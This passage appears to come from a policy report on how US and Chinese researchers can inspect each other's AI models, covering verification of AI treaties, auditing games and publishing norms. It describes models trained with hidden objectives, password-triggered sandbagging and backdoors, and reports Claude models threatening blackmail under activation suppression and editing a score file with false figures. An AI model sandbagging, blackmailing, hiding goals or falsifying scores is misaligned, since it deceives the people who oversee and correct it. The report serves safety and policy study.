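Studies of leaks in the censorship also help censors. R1's reasoning mentions subjects that its answers omit, and a developer who read about this could train the model to keep them out of both. American officials who wanted more patriotic chatbots could likewise amplify the feature in Llama. Independent groups, by contrast, have already altered R1 to answer political questions it used to refuse, while keeping most of its ability. People can use the same kind of access to weaken a model's safeguards against misuse, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable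 to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains.

An examiner who publishes such findings cannot choose who uses them. The risk seems modest for the censorship studies, because Chinese developers can run the same comparisons on their own models and, unlike outsiders, know what data they trained on.

### Who can examine whose models

As of late November 2026, American researchers could still examine more of China's best models than Chinese researchers could of America's, because Chinese companies typically publish their models' weights. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a ranking led by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, whose weights are closed, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47.

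Chinese researchers can download American open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4. Fudan University has already trained autoencoders for every layer of Llama, another American model. Jiralerspong and Bricken published their code, so a Chinese laboratory could run the same comparison to look for American political slants. But the House committee found that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance. The open American models are also well behind the closed ones that matter most to a rival.

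Chinese developers also learn about closed American models by collecting their outputs. The House committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to do this and copy the models' abilities. A developer can use outputs to train a new model to imitate an old one, but can't tell from them which features produced an answer.

American evaluators can also measure both countries' models closely, while Beijing can do so only for its own. In July 2026 the British and American institutes compared Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of closed American models whose outer safeguards had been switched off, which requires the developers' help. On average Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the most capable American models (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment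 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

If scientists publish a more reliable way to find hidden features, American agencies can use it immediately on leading Chinese models, while Chinese agencies can use it on second-tier American models. Washington also has less need for an inspection agreement, because it already has the kind of access to leading Chinese models that Beijing would need an agreement to get to closed American ones. Beijing would gain more from reciprocal access, but American companies would give up much more than Chinese companies to provide it.

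American policy could narrow the gap. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's frontier-model strategy may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If American companies responded by releasing stronger open models, Chinese researchers would have better ones to examine. Washington has also considered restricting Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Without a research exemption, such restrictions could prevent some American scientists from studying those models.

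China could also end this imbalance in access. The House committee notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and the commerce ministry's draft export rules might cover open weights. American agencies would keep the models they had already downloaded but would need the developer's permission to examine newer ones, as Chinese researchers already do for Claude.

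## Could interpretability tools check a rival's closed models under an agreement?

Interpretability tools cannot yet check a rival's closed models reliably enough for an agreement to depend on them. They might later help settle a few narrow claims that both sides agreed to test, but if violations were rare, most alarms would still be false. A state can examine open-weight models without permission, but it can inspect a closed model only if the developer grants access, so the two governments would need a procedure that both trust.

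Two reports work out such procedures in detail. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the American and Chinese governments could each check that the other was keeping a treaty on AI. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose ways to oversee any project that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Both reports deal mostly with how to get the right model and honest records to an inspector, and much less with what tests the inspector should then run. Scher and Thiergart think effective tests may need access to a model's internals. Baker and colleagues include activations, "if desired", in the data that rules could cover, but treat the design of good tests as a separate problem.

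### Choosing the claim

An audit begins with a declaration. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, every organisation with a large number of AI chips declares where they are and what it did with them. The declaration includes model weights, training data and code, which go into secured machines so that the rival cannot read them. The inspecting side then has four things to establish:

- The declared models and outputs really came about as claimed.
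- They have the properties that the agreement requires.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale AI work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

Interpretability can help inspectors check the models a state declares, but it cannot help them find hidden ones. This limits its value, because a state that wants to cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a probe would catch a banned ability in a declared model 80 per cent of the time, while inspectors would find a hidden data centre 30 per cent of the time. The state would train the banned model in the hidden data centre, and the chance of catching it would be about 30 per cent, however good the probe was.

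The claim also has to be testable. Inspectors could test whether a probe for knowledge of nerve agents scores above an agreed value on an agreed set of questions, but not whether a model "is safe". A model could pass the probe test and still be dangerous in other ways. Baker and colleagues find the same problem with simpler rules, such as a limit on a benchmark score, which is easy to check but may not capture the harm that the governments wanted to prevent.

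Narrow claims are also easier to check. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an experiment described below, automated investigators often had the right clue but failed to see what it meant. *AuditBench* concludes that checking a hypothesis about a model is much easier than thinking of the right one. When an agreement names the forbidden property, the inspector already has the hypothesis to check.

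### Proving that the inspected model is the one in use

A developer could show inspectors a harmless model and run a different one. To detect this, Scher and Thiergart propose comparing hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and changing a single weight changes the string. During the audit, a secure chip would calculate the hash of the weights and the code and sign it with a secret key stored in the chip. The chips that serve the model to its users would do the same. If the hashes match, the model is the same, and the inspectors have learned nothing about the weights. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method is one to four years away, provided that the chips can keep their keys secret from a well-funded government.

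Exact matching is awkward because developers often change a model between testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a signed log of every change, which an inspector could use to confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Such a log might be enough for checking a benchmark score, but it is less satisfactory for a probe, which may become less accurate as the activations it reads change. Inspectors would probably have to repeat the probe's accuracy tests after each update.

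Inspectors may also want to confirm how the developer trained the model. They can pick random stretches of the declared training run, repeat them on machines they control, and check whether they get roughly the same weights. They can similarly repeat a model's answers, though Baker and colleagues identify six things that can make the results differ. One is that in a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of expert for one user's request can depend on the other requests the computer is processing at the same time. The activations can then differ too, which would matter to anyone reading them with a probe. Inspectors can solve this by replaying the whole batch of requests together.

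Interpretability adds almost nothing to checking whether two models are identical, since comparing their hashes is easier and more certain than comparing their features.

### Giving inspectors access without losing the weights

The weights of a frontier model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and the inspecting side may not want to reveal its test questions either. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, is one way to protect both. Each side supplies encrypted data, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both sides have approved, then signs the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

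The chips may not be secure enough for use between rival states. Baker and colleagues report that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of this technology and related security features. A Chinese inspector would also have to trust a chip that an American company designed. The two sides could instead use a small cluster that they both guard. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers, and the inspected side would control everything that leaves the room.

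The second arrangement works only if inspectors need to take out very little information. Baker and colleagues would ideally release only a yes or no, and they warn that even a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm or some of the training data. This favours probes over sparse autoencoders. A probe's result can be a single bit showing whether a score crossed a threshold. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features, and 50 features with a 200-character description each would come to about 10 kilobytes of information on the model's contents. Under a strict limit, inspectors could use an autoencoder inside the room but could take out only a verdict.

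A probe works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, whereas a questionnaire works on any model. The two sides would therefore have to train the probe inside the secured facility, using examples they had both approved. The finished probe would contain some information about the model, so it would have to stay in the facility or be destroyed.

Inspectors need more freedom if they want to explore a model rather than run a fixed test. For tests that involve a model's internals or further training, Scher and Thiergart think that human inspectors in a jointly trusted data centre may work better than a locked program, because it is hard to specify in advance every operation an inspector may perform. Human inspectors remember what they see, however, so Scher and Thiergart also suggest an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both countries design and that reports only the final result.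 Baker and colleagues make a similar suggestion and add that an AI agent's memory, unlike a human inspector's, can be wiped. Each side would first have to be sure that the agent had no hidden loyalty to the other, a fault that auditors of AI models still struggle to find.

A neutral body could test both sides' models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, assigns testing to a technical body, and member states would not get access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. The draft cites as a precedent the START I nuclear treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share telemetry, the readings that a missile sends back during a test flight. Each side learned a good deal about the other's missiles from these readings without anyone handing over a missile, and activations could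 serve a similar purpose for models. But the body's director-general could release detailed findings to other states or the public to reduce the risk of human extinction, and a developer might fear that this would expose its secrets.

### The certified sensors of the Open Skies Treaty

Bucknall and colleagues offer the Open Skies Treaty as a model for limited checks, and it shows what agreeing on an instrument involves. On its flights, an ordinary camera is allowed to show objects down to about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. The members certify each type of sensor together. The observed country can inspect the aircraft before takeoff and send its own people on the flight.

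The two governments would need similar rules for a probe, specifying the layer it reads, the examples used to train it, the questions the model is asked during the test, and the score that counts as an alarm. They could certify the method on open-weight models, some with a planted violation and some without, and record how often it missed a violation or raised a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues have published models with planted faults that could serve as a starting point, and both countries could run the tests at home.

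Probes are harder to calibrate than aerial cameras. Engineers can calculate a camera's resolution from its lens and the height of the aircraft, and it is the same over Kansas as over Siberia, but a probe's error rates depend on the model being checked. Rates measured on an open model with 70 billion weights may be a poor guide to the rates on a closed model many times larger, and nobody could measure them on the closed model without already knowing whether it violated the agreement.

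A developer expecting inspection may also make its model harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues see this problem with every technical check, and they suggest publishing some details of the checks and keeping others secret. This would differ from Open Skies, in which everyone knows exactly what the sensors can do.

Political disputes can also lead states to leave a treaty even when they have agreed on the monitoring instruments. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of violating it, and Russia left the following year.

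### How well auditors find planted faults

The best evidence on detection comes from auditing games, in which one group hides a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had neither, failed. Because the successful teams had both, the result doesn't show how much white-box access would help without the data, and a rival state might be even less willing to hand over its training data than to let a probe read activations.

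Other games have tested for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models. Two had learned to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, one across many subjects and the other in only a few. The other three were honest. A second team had to flag a model on any test where it scored at least 10 percentage points below its real ability. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access (questions and answers only) was not enough to identify the sandbaggers. A government would particularly want to catch sandbagging, since an agreement that banned dangerous abilities would give developers a reason to hide them.

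*AuditBench* is the largest of these experiments and the least encouraging for interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, hostility to AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to confess. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated the models. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent examined every model 16 times with each set of tools.

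| Tool, in addition to chat | Needs activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many varied prompts for the model to continue as plain text | No | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied prompts with the start of the answer already written | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated tester, Petri | No | 30.9% |
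| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The results for white-box tools depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the easiest group, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but with their features the agent found the hostility to AI regulation in eight runs out of 16, compared with one with chat alone. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, led to 14 successful runs, but two of the prompting tools reached 15.

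Honesty steering often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Under a treaty, an inspector who relied on such a report could accuse a government of something its developers had never done.

These results seem to conflict with *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of how to defend models against backdoors and secret loyalties. It holds that white-box methods can often find backdoors that questioning misses, and that questioning alone seems insufficient for national security. The findings probably differ because the faults do. Several of the behaviours in *AuditBench* show up in ordinary conversation, so varied questions tend to bring them out. A backdoor has no visible effect until its trigger appears, so an inspector who doesn't know the trigger could question the model for years without finding it. *AI Integrity* also recommends checking the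 training data alongside the model, and acknowledges that both kinds of testing face significant challenges.

All of this evidence comes from faults that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such narrow training leaves traces that may be easier to find than a fault that develops gradually. *AuditBench* also contains no clean models, and the agent knows that there is a fault to find, so the experiment cannot show how often an auditor would report a fault in a clean model. An investigator who makes ten guesses and gets one right has also made nine wrong accusations. That is acceptable in a laboratory but would ruin an inspection regime.

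### What an alarm would mean

The rate of false alarms matters because most inspected models would probably be compliant. Suppose that 5 per cent of models violate the agreement, that the tool catches 80 per cent of violations, and that it also raises an alarm on 10 per cent of compliant models. (These rates are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a closed frontier model.) Out of 1,000 models, 50 violate the agreement and 950 don't. The tool raises an alarm on 40 of the violators and 95 of the compliant models. The chance that an alarm is correct is therefore

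P(violation given alarm) = 40 / (40 + 95) = 0.296

or about 30 per cent. Seven alarms in ten are false, although the tool is right about each kind of model at least 80 per cent of the time. The other 865 models pass, and 10 of them are violators the tool missed, so a model with a clean result has about a 1 per cent chance of violating the agreement.

The answer depends heavily on how common violations were to begin with:

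| Share of models in violation | Chance that an alarm is correct | Chance that a model with a clean result is in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

The two governments would disagree about which row applied. An American official who thinks China probably cheats would treat an alarm as near-proof, while a Chinese official who knows of no violation would blame a fault in the instrument. Each could be reasoning correctly given what he believes, so an alarm would do little to resolve the disagreement unless false alarms were very rare. If only 1 per cent of compliant models set off the alarm, it would be correct 81 per cent of the time even if just 5 per cent of models broke the agreement.

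A clean result is also weaker evidence than it looks. It lowers the probability of a violation from 5 to 1 per cent, so most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that only 5 per cent of models violate the agreement. If the inspected side had prepared for the test and the tool caught only 20 per cent of violations, a clean result would lower the probability only to 4.5 per cent, which would hardly justify an inspection.

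False alarms would also be frequent enough to cause regular disputes. If each compliant model had a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged and the errors were independent, a country that submitted 12 compliant models in a year would have a 72 per cent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9¹²).

### Acting on a 30 per cent finding

Baker and colleagues set out increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings, such as a 30 per cent chance of a violation, which is far too high to ignore but does not come close to justifying an accusation. The inspecting side can first ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts like those used under arms control treaties. It can then investigate the suspicious model more closely. If doubts remain, it can demand more intrusive access, then demand a pause in some or all of the other side's AI computing, and finally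 impose part of a penalty.

If an alarm means a 30 per cent chance of a violation, the obvious response is a second test. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are unrelated. Of the 135 models that raised an alarm, it would flag 32 of the 40 violators and 9 or 10 of the 95 compliant models, so a second alarm would raise the chance of a violation to 77 per cent. Without a second alarm, the chance would fall to about 9 per cent. But running the same probe again would add almost nothing, and a different probe trained on the same examples would probably make many of the same mistakes. Another type of evidence, such as a search of the declared training data or interviews with staff, would be more useful.

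A pause would be hard to defend at this stage unless the danger is so great that even a 30 per cent chance of it justifies stopping the other side's work, which might be true of a model that could help to design a pandemic virus. For most other violations, a pause would impose a heavy burden on the other side that would usually turn out to be undeserved.

An alarm gives the inspecting side a reason to seek more intrusive access to the rival's model, so a government that wanted the rival's secrets would benefit from a tool that raised many alarms. This is a strong reason to set the alarm threshold before the first inspection and to limit what follows an alarm. The agreement should also constrain the inspected side. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can treat it as a sign of one. Under such a rule,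 a state could contest a probe's result but could not turn the inspectors away without violating the agreement.

### Claims that other methods check better

Many of the claims that governments care about concern computers, files and people, and interpretability has little to offer there.

| Claim | Better evidence | What interpretability could add |
|---|---|---|
| The training run stayed under a computing limit | Chip records, power and network sensors, repeating parts of the run | Nothing |
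| There are no secret data centres | Tracking chips from the factory, whistleblowers, intelligence | Nothing |
| The model in use is the one inspected | Signed hashes | Almost nothing |
| The training data contained no banned material | Searching the declared data on secured machines | A check on whether the model knows the material anyway |
| The model is not hiding an ability | Letting testers train it further | Perhaps a warning sign |
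| The model has no backdoor or secret loyalty | Varied prompting and a search of the training data | Leads to follow, and possibly the backdoor itself |

Computing power is easier to check because it leaves physical traces. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data centre has 10,000 chips and an agreement covers 90 days, which makes 900,000 chip-days. The operator declares work that accounts for 850,000, and inspectors confirm this by repeating random samples of it. Their power sensors could be wrong by 5 per cent of the total, or 45,000 chip-days. Adding this to the 50,000 undeclared chip-days leaves at most 95,000 unexplained. If a forbidden training run would take 300,000, inspectors can rule it out there without understanding any model's weights.

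This method has two weaknesses. Scher and Thiergart point out that operators often make chips repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper may use 1.5 times as many. An operator could exaggerate this waste to hide other work. Better algorithms also reduce the computing the forbidden run needs, just as they loosen export thresholds that count only hardware. If that computing fell threefold in a year, as earlier estimates suggested, the run would take 100,000 chip-days, slightly more than the 95,000 left unexplained. If it fell sixfold, which Ho and colleagues gave in 2025 as a central but very uncertain estimate, the run would take only 50,000 and would fit within the unexplained chip-days.

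Researchers are working on better instruments for this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record an AI cluster's traffic so that inspectors could later compare it with the declared work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, grouped by purpose: finding covert projects, monitoring declared organisations, verifying what known chips are doing, and stopping dangerous knowledge from spreading. Most of the technical checks are no more ready than interpretability. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around both chips' security features and external sensors.

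The methods that could start soonest depend on people. A developer's employees know things that no test of a finished model can reveal, including whether a stronger model exists. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors to GPT-4 and 712 to Google's Gemini, any of whom could report a violation if an agreement protected them from punishment. Baker and colleagues also caution that a government could confine a secret project to a few carefully watched people, and that AI may reduce the number of engineers such a project needs.

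## Can methods be shared while findings about particular models are withheld?

Laboratories can share most interpretability methods while withholding what those methods reveal about their own models, and Anthropic and Google already do roughly this. Withholding the findings protects a model's secrets fairly well but does little to prevent capability spillover, because a rival that wants to build better models learns more from a general idea than from a fact about one model. Reliable audits of closed models are still some way off, so for now researchers in rival countries learn from each other mainly through what each side publishes.

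### Five layers of output

Interpretability research produces theory, software, trained tools and findings about particular models. Theory includes general claims, such as the superposition hypothesis, and general methods, such as the formula for a probe. Software implements the methods. Trained tools, such as sparse autoencoders, work only on the model whose activations they were trained on. Findings can concern an open model or a developer's own closed one.

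| Layer | What a rival gains | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Better understanding of its own models, and sometimes ideas for improving them | Nothing directly |
| Software | Engineering time | Little, though code for very large models suggests that its makers have one |
| Tools trained on one model | Computing time if it has the weights, almost nothing if it doesn't | Rough size, and hints about the training data |
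| Findings about an open model | Knowledge it could have got by itself, but sooner | Weaknesses and biases, and perhaps those of closed models with similar training |
| Findings about the developer's own closed model | Some idea of what the model can do and where it fails, which it can't check | Weaknesses, training methods and, for an unreleased model, abilities that nobody outside knew about |

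A trained tool gives away the model's size through its shape. Each column of an autoencoder's decoder is as long as the activation it rebuilds, so anyone who opens the file can read off the activation's length, d. If the developer releases one autoencoder for each layer, the number of files gives the number of layers, L. A layer of a standard transformer has about 12d² weights, so

number of weights ≈ 12 × L × d²

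By this estimate, a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers has about 64 billion parameters. The estimate would be much too low for a mixture-of-experts model, since it leaves out the extra experts. The features are a weaker clue to the training data. A dictionary with many detailed features for patient records, for example, suggests that the model saw a lot of them, but the researcher's choice of texts for training the autoencoder also affects which features appear.

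A capable rival could discover on its own anything that others find in an open model. Publishing these findings can still do harm, because nobody can recall the weights, and a known weakness remains useful to attackers for as long as people run the model. A government might also hide a weakness in a rival's open model from everyone, including the developer, because it hoped to exploit that weakness.

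### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens is a recent example of a company publishing a method and some of its findings but keeping the weights. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the internal patterns that a model could put into words. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activation h changes the final layer's activation, at the same point in the text and at all later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

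J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The lens then uses J in place of all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For example, when Claude has to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8.

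Anthropic released the prompts from the experiments and code for the lens. It also worked with Neuronpedia on a demonstration that uses open models, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). A laboratory in Shanghai can therefore run the lens on Qwen, but Anthropic keeps the weights of the Claude models in the paper.

The paper also numbers Claude's layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. This makes models of different depths easier to compare without revealing how many layers Claude has. Releasing Claude's lens matrices would reveal that number. It would also reveal the length of the activations, d, because each matrix J is d by d. At the final layer, J only rescales, so the lens vectors are W_U multiplied by a constant, and publishing them would disclose part of the model's weights.

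Some of the published findings about Claude are unflattering. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed patterns like these, it sometimes threatened blackmail. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures.

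A rival could do little harm with these results. Suppressing a pattern requires the weights, so nobody can use the finding to make Claude blackmail people through Anthropic's service. The results matter more to someone deciding how far to trust American safety tests. Gurnee and colleagues also scored Opus 4.6 on how strongly "fictional" and "simulation" appeared in the lens, compared with a hundred unrelated words. The score was higher in 12 of 16 test suites than in Anthropic's own coding sessions with the model. A Chinese official could cite this as evidence that good test results from American companies mean less than they seem. Developers in both countries could use it to write more realistic tests.

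Anthropic chose which findings to publish, and outsiders cannot tell what it left out. Companies normally do this, but it limits how useful the papers are to a rival government, which would have to assume that Anthropic withheld the worst results.

Google's *Gemma Scope* also releases trained tools, but they are built for an open model, so their shape revealed nothing new about it. The same is true of Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope*. For its closed Gemini models, Google DeepMind has published a paper on building probes. The probes would be of little use without Gemini's weights, but having them could help someone who stole the weights get around the probes.

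### Where the line blurs

Sharing a method while withholding findings is hardest when the method has to be tested on a frontier model to show that it works. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models, and they leave open whether smaller ones have an equally rich set of patterns that they can put into words. In one experiment, they told models to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying out an unrelated sentence. The concept tended to appear in the lens more often in larger models. If they had withheld all findings about Claude and published results only for small open models, the lens might have looked less useful than it is. Readers can't tell whether a method works on frontier models without results from one, and those results are findings about a closed model.

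An example chosen to illustrate a method can also reveal a model's abilities. One of the paper's illustrations shows Sonnet 4.5 recognising a protein's function from its raw sequence. This discloses nothing secret, since the model is publicly available and anyone can ask it about proteins. But if the illustration came from an unreleased model, a rival could learn about a biology skill that the developer had not announced.

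Publishing a method properly also means describing its blind spots. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens may miss a harmful behaviour that training has reinforced until it runs automatically. An inspector would need this warning, but it would also help a government hide something from inspection. Withholding it would be worse, because honest users would trust the lens too much.

The paper also introduces a training method called counterfactual reflection training. The developer trains the model on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles. The model then behaves better in ordinary, uninterrupted use, without being trained on that behaviour directly. On a test of deception, removing the implanted concepts from the activations undid part of the gain. The method reveals no secrets about Claude, so under the table's categories it is theory and safe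 to publish. But a censor could replace the ethical principles with political ones. RAND makes the same point about reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can train a model towards Communist Party ideology as readily as towards values that Americans support. It is not yet clear how widely the new method works.

A developer can reduce these problems by reporting only summary results for its closed models, but readers then have less to check. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the lens to an AI agent that investigated transcripts of Opus 4.6. In four of six cases, the agent did about as well as it did with a much more resource-intensive method that describes activations in sentences. The paper gives details of the cases. In one, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 but finally gave 48. In another, it replied entirely in Russian to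 a despairing message written in English. Without such details, the four-of-six result would be of little use to another laboratory and probably of no use to a distrustful government.

Outside reviewers can make up for some of what readers cannot see. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of discussion in May and June 2026 with Jack Lindsey, who supervised the research. Anthropic was still revising its paper, partly in response to their queries. Their theory of the brain had inspired much of the work, so they were well placed to object to how the paper used it. Anthropic published remarks by invited experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a competitor, also commented on earlier versions. American export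 rules generally allow authors to send a manuscript to foreign reviewers before publication, so Chinese scientists could probably do the same job, though they would still have to rely on Anthropic's account of what happened inside Claude.

### The debate over publishing

In 2023, AI safety researchers debated whether to publish interpretability work at all. They worried about speeding up AI progress in general and said little about rival states, but their arguments apply to rival states too.

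Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed deciding case by case, weighing how easily a result advances alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) against how much it could advance capabilities. They would widely publish work that has little potential to advance capabilities, and show work that has a lot of that potential to a few trusted people and organisations first. They expected a small number of decisions to matter far more than the rest, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

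Their rule is difficult to apply, partly for a reason they give themselves. They think interpretability will probably help capabilities roughly in proportion to how useful it becomes for safety. If the proportion were exact, every result would have the same ratio of benefit to harm, and the rule would give no basis for choosing between results. It is useful only where the ratio differs. They suggest, for example, that a sparse-coding scheme for separating overlapping features in a model is less likely to improve models than a fundamental insight into transformers that did the same job.

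Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that if the field progressed, researchers would have to start working privately before their work led to serious improvements in AI capabilities. He expected such improvements to come before any interpretability research good enough to make a real difference to safety. He supported the field, did not think it was yet close to insights that would significantly improve AI, and accepted that secrecy would hold back its growth. He hoped for a network of people in different organisations who would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

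It is hard to know when to stop publishing. One sympathetic reader suggested stopping when "it feels like you're really getting somewhere", but that criterion is vague. H3's design drew on Anthropic's research on induction heads in the same year that research was published, so the research was already public by the time anyone could see that use.

A commenter replying to Soares compares interpretability tools with early cars and with PyTorch, a popular software library for building neural networks. The commenter argues that such tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes, which secrecy would prevent. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their models fairly easily. This argument is most convincing for software and applies less to a single theoretical insight, which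 a small group might find and use without outside help.

Openness can also bring in researchers. Many academics who could work on interpretability will publish something in any case, and more of them may choose it over work that simply makes models stronger if the field is open and respected. Critics answer that interesting papers also attract people who want to make models stronger, and they cite Hyena. Another commenter on Soares's essay gives a reason to expect more such cases: trial and error becomes more expensive as models grow, so companies may turn to interpretability for ideas they used to find by tinkering.

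A network like the one Soares wants would be difficult to extend to a rival state, because American and Chinese members could not tell whether each other's employers had used an idea in their next training runs. The network would probably end up limited to allied countries, and Chinese laboratories outside it would have less reason to keep publishing work like *Qwen-Scope*. A government would also weigh who gains more, which neither Soares nor Hobbhahn and Chan were discussing. It might withhold a result its rival needed, even if their rule would release it, or release one its rival already had, even if their rule would restrict it.

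### Permissive action links

Nuclear locks are the usual precedent for sharing a safety method between enemies while keeping the rest secret. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision on 6 June 1962 to buy these locks, called permissive links, for all the nuclear weapons that the United States had placed or would place with NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. In the same period, the United States described the basic design, which is what this report calls theory, to the Soviet Union but withheld the secrets of its own weapons.

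RAND concludes from the episode that sharing was easier because experts from the two sides already had a history of contact. The United States had less contact with experts in China and Pakistan, which hindered sharing the locks with those countries even though circumstances tended to favour it. American and Chinese interpretability researchers already use each other's tools and sometimes write papers together, so they have more to build on than American and Chinese nuclear experts did.

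The analogy fails on the point that matters most to export-control officials. Learning how a bomb's lock works does not help anyone build a better bomb, but interpretability research shows how the model itself works, and it has occasionally helped people build more efficient models.

The cases also differ in how much the recipient can test for itself. Soviet engineers could try the idea behind the locks on their own weapons without seeing it work in an American one. A Chinese laboratory can likewise try the Jacobian lens on Qwen, but it needs American results to learn whether the lens still works on models more powerful than any it has. The American government also controlled the locks and could decide what to tell Moscow, whereas companies and universities produce most interpretability research, and much of it is public before any official considers whether to share it.

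International encryption standards may be a closer precedent. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could agree on standards for protecting model weights, much as countries have worked together on cryptographic standards while keeping their own secure implementations private. A laboratory that publishes a probing technique but withholds its probes wants a similar division between shared methods and secrets. But cryptographers design their methods to stay secure when an attacker knows exactly how they work, and interpretability researchers cannot yet guarantee this for probes.
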